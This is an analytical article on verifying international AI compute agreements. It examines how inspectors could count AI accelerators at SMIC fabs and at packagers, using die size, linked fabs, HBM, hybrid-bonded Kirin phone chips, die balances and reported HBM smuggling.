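*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. It finds fab inspections in only three, including a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Six, including the Oxford report, call for tracking chip production, so at least three proposals call for tracking without fab inspections.

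Koopmanschap and Barten consider this part of the problem solvable at present. They argue that the supply chain is narrow enough for inspectors to follow each AI chip from fabrication to its data centre, even if an agreement lowers its limit on computing power. Their argument is based on TSMC, three memory makers and ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it applies poorly to SMIC. On a mixed line, inspectors have to find the accelerators before they can track them. If they do this by sampling, a lower limit makes the task harder, because a violation then requires fewer lots. The argument therefore holds only if inspectors check every lot.

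Scher and colleagues come closest to discussing mixed production when they claim that phone and AI chips are easy to tell apart. Elsewhere in the notes to the same article, they write that monitoring chip production is complicated because a chip's function is hard to discern from the outside. Both statements can be true because phone processors are small enough to distinguish from AI chips, but server processors are not.

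Their draft also covers facilities "potentially producing" AI chips, which would include every 7nm-class line, even one whose operator claims to make only Kirins. The draft requires AI chip production to stop where tracking isn't feasible. For SMIC, this has the same weakness as a complete ban, because someone would still have to check the line.

Scher and colleagues ask governments to avoid housing AI chips with other hardware in data centres, because mixing them makes verification harder, but they make no such request for fabs. If SMIC moved all accelerator production to a separate building, inspectors could treat any large die on the remaining lines as a reason to investigate. SMIC could then no longer shift machines between products, which would be expensive because its fabs run almost full. Server processors, whose dies can also be large, would have to move too to keep the rule simple.

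The proposals also differ on how ready fab inspections are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates them as highly feasible within a year. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which shares an author with it, rates their readiness as medium, meaning they need significant work before use. The first rating seems reasonable for a line that makes only accelerators, since cameras and audits already exist. The second is closer to right for SMIC, because the infrared check and any trusted camera would need development.

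Arms control offers a partial precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at a factory gate could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. They didn't need to enter the factory, because a missile is hard to hide. Wafers are easier to hide, since a lot of 25 contains about 3 kg of silicon and fits into a box that one person can carry. Chemical weapons inspections are therefore a better model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes how inspectors tour the plant, agree on a plan, examine the equipment and review the records, with more scrutiny for more dangerous chemicals. A chip inspectorate could similarly check small dies quickly and large dies more closely.

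### Two fabs joined by a track

All these checks assume that the inspector knows the fab's boundaries. Patel and colleagues report that an overhead track connects two of SMIC's fabs, which makes them one fab for production, but they were still separate under US export controls in October 2024. One was on a trade blacklist and worked on advanced logic for AI chips, while the other could import "dual use" machines because it supposedly ran only older processes.

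Patel and colleagues believe that the second building's machines also work on advanced wafers, but they infer this from the track and don't report seeing it happen. Even the possibility matters for an inspection. If lots spent 30% of their time in the second building, an inspector who counted only those in the first would find about 2,000 of 2,900. SMIC could also hide undeclared lots there during a visit. One percent of the total is 29 carriers, which the track could probably move in the time inspectors take to put on cleanroom suits.

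The inspected area therefore has to include both buildings, the track and any storage along it, so the inspector has to sample more lots. If the second building starts another 1,200 lots a month on older processes, eight undeclared lots would be hidden among 2,000 instead of 800, and the inspector would need 624 draws instead of 249 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

The track may also be the cheapest place to monitor. Every carrier that crosses has to pass the same point, where a tag reader and a die-grid camera could record it in both directions. Inspectors could then stop carriers from crossing during a count and take most of their samples from the advanced line, provided they had checked the buildings for other connections.

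Patel and colleagues describe similar neighbouring fabs among those they link to Huawei. Pengjin, which was free to import most foreign equipment, was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, a blacklisted maker of advanced logic. Workers could carry or drive wafers between the two, so inspectors would have to watch the doors of both buildings.

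## What packaging reveals and where it misleads

A monitor who has measured the dies on a wafer may still not be able to tell what they are for, because a 400 mm² die can belong to a server processor or an accelerator. Packaging connects the die to its memory, power supply and any neighbouring dies, and these differ more between products than bare silicon does. Other companies do much of this work, which gives a monitor a second place to look.

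### Two routes to a finished chip

For both kinds of chip, a machine first deposits contact bumps (tiny solder balls or copper pillars) across the whole wafer. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, and the packager discards those that failed wafer sort.

A phone processor sits face down on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the chip's closely spaced bumps to the more widely spaced contacts on the phone's main board. The memory, in its own package, sits on top. In the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner found a thin layer of wiring between the two that carries the memory's signals around the processor. They call it an organic interposer, where "organic" means made of a plastic-like material. The processor and the memory chips are the only silicon in the package.

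An accelerator with HBM needs a much larger interposer, usually a piece of silicon carrying only copper wiring. The packager places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on the interposer, where thousands of fine wires connect them. It then mounts the interposer on a substrate and adds a lid or plate to carry off heat.

Both products can contain an interposer, so a packager's order that mentions only an "interposer" reveals little. An order for a silicon interposer is more informative. The one in an Ascend 950DT would have to hold two 400 mm² dies and four HBM stacks of roughly 110 mm² each, so with gaps it might measure 1,400 mm². About 33 interposers of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer, so 100,000 packages would take about 3,000 interposer wafers, which an inspector could count separately from the logic wafers.

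However, Huawei may not use silicon interposers for every Ascend. On the website traeai, a translated summary of a Huawei paper mentions "2.5D fan-out packaging", in which layers of wiring built up in plastic can replace the silicon. The summary is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to base a count on interposer wafers alone.

The table shows what each step adds. The bump spacings are typical industry values, not measurements of Huawei's chips.

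| Step | Phone processor | Accelerator with HBM | What a monitor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact bumps | About 100 µm apart or more | About 40–55 µm apart | Whether the die will go onto fine wiring |
| Cutting | Hundreds of small dies | Fewer than 150 large dies | Nothing beyond the die grid |
| Assembly | Processor under a memory package | Several dies beside memory | Usually the class of chip |
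| Final test | Around 10 W | Hundreds of watts | The class, and whether the chip works |

Bump spacing gives the earliest hint, at the start of packaging and test, which together take about six weeks. A server processor built from several dies may need equally fine bumps, so the spacing isn't proof. Assembly is usually decisive, but by then the wafer has been in production for about four months.

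Epoch AI names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian among the Chinese firms that have built expertise over decades of outsourced packaging work. SJ Semiconductor, a joint venture founded by SMIC and JCET, specialises in bumping and 2.5D packaging. A packager knows how many dies go into each package, which is why US rules have relied on packagers' attestations. Knowing only which company packaged a chip is much less informative, since the same company may handle phone chips, server chips and accelerators. According to SemiAnalysis, JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity to stack CXMT's memory wafers into HBM, a step that foreign memory makers do themselves.

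An outside analyst might get more from a packager's listing prospectus. Chinese prospectuses usually break revenue down by business line and list the largest customers' shares of it, though they sometimes use code names for the customers. Dividing 2.5D packaging revenue by an assumed price per package would give a rough number of packages, but that number would include any server or network chips packaged the same way.

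### An accelerator without HBM

The notes to the draft treaty list large HBM capacity among the signs of an AI chip, but the Ascend 950PR probably has no HBM.

Epoch AI infers this from three pieces of evidence. In a purported picture of the 950PR, the modules that seem to be memory sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The chip's memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move to and from memory each second, is also low for HBM at 1.6 terabytes per second. A 910C with the same 128 GB of memory has twice the bandwidth. The 950PR was already in volume production in early 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR, the memory used in phones, but very little HBM.

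None of this rules out a custom design. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could have made a special memory for Huawei, perhaps a hybrid of ordinary memory and HBM, since a part for one customer needn't follow an industry standard. If so, the drafters of a treaty that refers to "HBM" would have to specify whether such a hybrid counts.

Slower memory suits the 950PR because Huawei designed the chip for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the user's whole prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. The model then produces its answer piece by piece, rereading its stored parameters each time, so memory bandwidth matters more. By using the 950PR for prefill, Huawei can save its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles the later stage better.

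Epoch AI estimates that a test for HBM would miss half of Huawei's Ascend chips this year and about 43% of their computing power. It would also miss Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which Epoch AI compares to Huawei's 950PR. The two chips have similar arithmetic speed and bandwidth, and neither uses HBM.

Memory purchases don't distinguish accelerators from phone chips either. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in some of the Kirin 9030 packages they examined, so CXMT may be supplying Huawei with LPDDR for its phones and similar memory for its accelerators.

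### A phone processor made from two dies

One of this year's accelerators no longer has HBM, while Huawei's best phone processor now uses a technique that people associate with data-centre chips. Huawei called the processor the Kirin 2026 in its research papers and now sells it as the Kirin 9050 Pro. Its circuits are spread over two dies joined face to face by hybrid bonding. Huawei calls this design method LogicFolding.

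Other companies already stack chips, but they generally put a whole function, such as extra cache (fast memory that holds data a processor is about to use), on its own die. LogicFolding divides individual circuit blocks between the two dies. A signal can then take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the chip, which saves time and energy. According to TrendForce, Huawei measured a 20% reduction in the length of typical wiring in the cores and up to 70% in some critical paths.

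Independent teardowns appeared around the Mate 90 launch. The Chinese review channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice through a chip, and the semiconductor researcher Kurnal published photographs of both dies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, the teardowns showed that the upper die holds most of the computing circuits, while the lower one holds mostly cache and the connections to memory, cameras and other parts of the phone. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* lists each die as 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or about 121 mm².

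The dies may come from different production processes. In *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Bùi puts the upper die on N+3 and the lower on N+2, and notes that neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. IT之家 attributes the same reading to a user of the social network X who studied the photographs. This reading fits the layout, because cache and external connections gain less from a newer process, but a laboratory would have to measure the transistors to be sure.

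If the reading is right, each of these phone chips uses wafers from both of SMIC's 7nm-class processes. The N+2 dies could also confuse an inspector who identifies chips by their floor plan, because they consist largely of memory blocks and interfaces and don't look like a complete phone processor on their own. A mask register would need an entry that links the two designs.

The teardown also improves the estimate of how many wafers these phones use, because it shows that the second layer is as large as the first, which was unclear before the launch. Each wafer therefore has room for about 525 dies, of which 79% work at the illustrative defect density of 0.2 per cm². If SMIC or a packager bonds whole wafers, it can't match good dies with good dies, so both dies work in only 62% of the stacks and a pair of wafers yields about 324 processors.

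| For one million phones | Wafers on N+3 | Wafers on N+2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 (one 137 mm² die) | 0 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro (two 121 mm² dies) | 3,100 | 3,100 | 6,200 |

These figures don't include bonding losses. An analyst who still assumed one die per phone would attribute about half of the Kirin 9050 Pro's wafers to some other product, most likely accelerators. The error is limited for now because Huawei uses the chip only in expensive models. IT之家 lists the Kirin 9030 for the standard Mate 90 and a Kirin 9035 for the Mate 90 Pro.

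### How the dies join, and how often it works

Hybrid bonding starts after both wafers have their wiring. A polishing machine makes their surfaces, which consist of small copper pads set in an insulating layer, almost perfectly flat. A bonding machine aligns the wafers face to face and presses them together until the insulating surfaces stick. Heat then makes the copper pads expand and fuse. Because the circuits lie between two layers of silicon, signals and power reach them through vertical copper connections called through-silicon vias. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 vias in the Kirin's lower die, where they and the space around them take up 8% of the usable area.

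The evidence favours bonding whole wafers over placing individual dies on a wafer. Bonding whole wafers requires the dies on both to line up, which fits the identical dimensions in Kurnal's photographs. *A time scaling theory for multi-layer electronic systems* (He, 2026), a paper by the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, also lists "wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding" among its keywords.

Huawei gives the pitch, the distance from one copper pad to the next, as 1.5 µm, with about 50 million connections between the dies. A grid with that spacing on a 121 mm² die has room for 54 million pads, so Huawei's figures are consistent with the measured area. Confirming the pitch would still require measuring the pads themselves. Tom's Hardware advises caution in comparing the pitch with other companies' figures, because it comes from Huawei's own paper. TSMC planned a 6 µm pitch for 2025, and Intel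 uses 9 µm. Huawei's smaller pitch is less surprising if it bonds whole wafers, since makers of memory and image sensors already do this at much finer pitches than chipmakers achieve when bonding individual dies.

The published claims about yield are harder to interpret. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, says the process has to meet a failure rate below 100 parts per million and a repair rate of 99.9%, which together should bring the yield close to 100%. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era* instead reports that Huawei claims to have achieved very low failure rates and high repair yields.

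Neither account makes clear what fails at that rate. If the rate applies to individual connections, 100 parts per million of 50 million connections would be 5,000 failures per chip. Repairing 99.9% of them would leave an average of five. Only 10–15% of the connections carry signals, and a chip can probably tolerate a few failed power connections, but that still leaves an average of 0.5 to 0.75 faulty signal connections per chip, and only about half to three fifths of chips would have none. A yield near 100% therefore requires a failure rate well below the stated limit, or a limit that refers to something else, such as whole chips.

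Even perfect bonding wouldn't repair dies that were already defective. Huawei uses the chip only in its top models, which IT之家 suggests may mean that the overall yield is still low. This is little more than a guess, because phone makers often reserve their best processors for expensive phones.

Defects are also a good reason not to stack accelerators yet. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Kirin 9020 dies work, which means about half of two-die stacks would work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, and about 1% of two-die stacks made from them. Heat makes the problem worse, because an Ascend uses hundreds of watts and a phone processor perhaps 10. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an accelerator until the Ascend 990, around 2030.

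For the next few years, two logic dies bonded at a pitch of 1.5 µm or less are therefore more likely to come from a phone than from an Ascend. Hybrid bonding at any pitch is weaker evidence of a phone because, according to the traeai summary's forecast, Ascends will include some at a coarser pitch before 2030. After 2030, even the fine pitch won't distinguish phones from Ascends.

Sales of bonding machines don't reveal the product either. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But the Kirin probably depends on machines that bond whole wafers, and the most important supplier of those, EV Group, publishes no accounts. China's memory maker YMTC also uses hybrid bonding, so an order for a bonding machine could be for memory production rather than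 phone chips or accelerators.

Experts disagree on why Huawei would bond whole wafers rather than individual dies. B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University says in TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* that machines for bonding individual dies are under strict export controls, but Epoch AI lists the same type of machine as uncontrolled. The choice affects wafer estimates because a manufacturer bonding individual dies could use only those that had passed a test, and a pair of Kirin wafers would then yield about 412 processors instead of 324.

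An inspector would also need to know where the bonding happens, but Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has said who does it. If it happens outside SMIC, the wafers leave the fab uncut and come back as one bonded wafer. An inspector who counted only bonded wafers would miss half of the silicon.

### Old dies in new packages

A package can show when it was assembled, but not when or where its dies were made. Ahmad and Wagner found a CXMT memory package marked with week 45 of 2025 in a phone that went on sale later that month. An Ascend package with a similar date could contain dies made years earlier.

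The TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C show how packaging can mislead. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* (2025) reports that TSMC responded to the teardown that found them by saying the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production and sales had stopped since then. If so, the silicon was at least about a year old when the teardown appeared. Counting that 910C as recent SMIC output would have been wrong about both the date and the factory.

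Huawei could wait because finished dies keep well in dry storage. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months, or by about June 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the rest of its foreign stockpile during 2026. Once that is gone, a new 910C will be better evidence of SMIC production, but it will still be uncertain when SMIC made the dies, because they can also be stored.

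An inspector can deal with this by keeping a balance of dies, much as nuclear inspectors keep a balance of uranium:

good dies received = dies sent to assembly + increase in the die bank

Suppose a packager finishes 100,000 Ascend 950s in a month and a fifth of its packages fail. It has to start 125,000 packages with two compute dies each, which takes 250,000 dies. If SMIC delivered 320,000 good dies that month, the die bank should have grown by 70,000. If the inspector finds that it grew by only 40,000, the missing 30,000 dies are enough to start 15,000 accelerators somewhere else.

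The balance requires access to storage sites as well as packaging plants, and the customer may own the stored dies. Chip identifiers could help, because many manufacturers use fuses on each die to record its lot, wafer and position on the wafer. If SMIC does this and shares the format, an inspector could read the identifiers from finished accelerators and match them to the fab's records. An outside analyst with one purchased chip could also read its identifier, but would have no records to match it against.

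### HBM on chips that don't work

HBM can also appear in packages that do no computing. SemiAnalysis reported that companies including CoAsia Electronics and Faraday had supplied China with non-functional chips that carried HBM, and that the logic was there only to get the memory into the country. According to Notebookcheck, the memory is then removed from the products, which a packager had assembled loosely for that purpose.

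The evidence is less firm than these descriptions suggest. Epoch AI says only that the two companies are "allegedly" involved in smuggling, based on analysts' inference from sharp rises in their monthly revenue. Notebookcheck's article states as fact that TSMC received a $1 billion fine, although the reports had described only a possible penalty, so its other details need some caution. Because revenue returned to normal, SemiAnalysis believes the shipments stopped after it exposed them, but it doesn't claim that all HBM smuggling has ended.

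Revenue is a rough guide to how much memory was involved. Epoch AI treats any revenue above the usual level as coming from smuggled HBM and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. At that price, $100 million in extra revenue would represent 6.7 million gigabytes, enough for about 52,000 Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses. If half of the extra revenue came from ordinary products, the figure would fall to about 26,000.

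A monitor who counts accelerators by their HBM would mistake such a chip for a working accelerator, then count the same HBM again when it later goes into a working Ascend. An analyst may also credit SMIC with a wafer it never made. Trying to run a program on the chip would expose it, but weighing or photographing the package wouldn't.

### The features that still separate the classes

Several features remain useful because they follow from what the chip has to do. The table compares them for the Kirin 9050 Pro, both versions of the Ascend 950, and a generic large server processor with 12 channels of DDR5, the usual server memory. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the Kirin has 64 memory data lines, as flagship phones usually do, and that the 950PR's memory runs at the same speed per line as the LPDDR5X in the Kirin 9030.

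| Feature | Kirin 9050 Pro | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Server processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main logic area | 241 mm² | About 800 mm² | About 800 mm² | Often several hundred mm² |
| Main logic dies | 2, stacked | 2, side by side | 2, side by side | Varies |
| HBM | No | Probably not | Yes | Usually not |
| Memory data lines | 64 | About 1,300 | About 4,100 | 768 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | About 0.08 | 1.6 | 4 | About 0.6 |
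| Power | Around 10 W | Hundreds of watts | Hundreds of watts | Hundreds of watts |

Total logic area still distinguishes the Ascend from the Kirin, although stacking has narrowed the gap. The Ascend has about 3.3 times the logic area of the stacked Kirin, compared with almost six times that of the single-die Kirin 9030. Even if both dies in the stacked Kirin had N+3's full density, the package would contain at most about 27 billion transistors by the US method, just under the 30-billion limit. The next stacked Kirin may well exceed that limit. An inspector has to add up the layers, because the package outline shows only one. X-rays can help. Ahmad and Wagner used an X-ray scan to infer the size of memory dies inside a closed package.

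The number of memory data lines distinguishes an accelerator from a phone processor better than the type of memory does. A 950PR needs about 20 times as many lines as a phone processor, whether its memory is LPDDR or Huawei's own design. An inspector can count the lines in the substrate or interposer wiring from the packager's design files, without seeing the logic. A designer could reduce the number, but the chip would then spend more time waiting for data.

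Power delivery is also hard to disguise. TechSoda reports that the new Kirin's cores run at 0.9 V. At that voltage, a 10 W chip draws about 11 amperes and a 500 W chip draws more than 550. An accelerator therefore needs many more power bumps and thicker copper in its substrate. Running the accelerator slowly would lower the current but leave the extra copper in place.

Final test provides a further check, because a chip that uses hundreds of watts needs a strong power supply and active cooling on the test bench. Both classes may use the same test machine, so an outside analyst learns little from a packager's purchases. An inspector should look at the parts that fit only one product, mainly the socket, the circuit board beneath it and the cooling head. A cheating customer could test its accelerators in its own server factory instead, so a packager without these parts may still be packaging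 accelerators.

Logic area, power and test equipment don't distinguish server processors from accelerators. Memory separates them better, but the 950PR has less than twice as many memory data lines as the server processor in the table, and future servers will probably have more. Where the lines go also helps tell them apart. A server processor's lines usually run through the bottom of the package to replaceable memory modules on the main board, whereas the purported picture of the 950PR shows large memory modules close to the compute dies.
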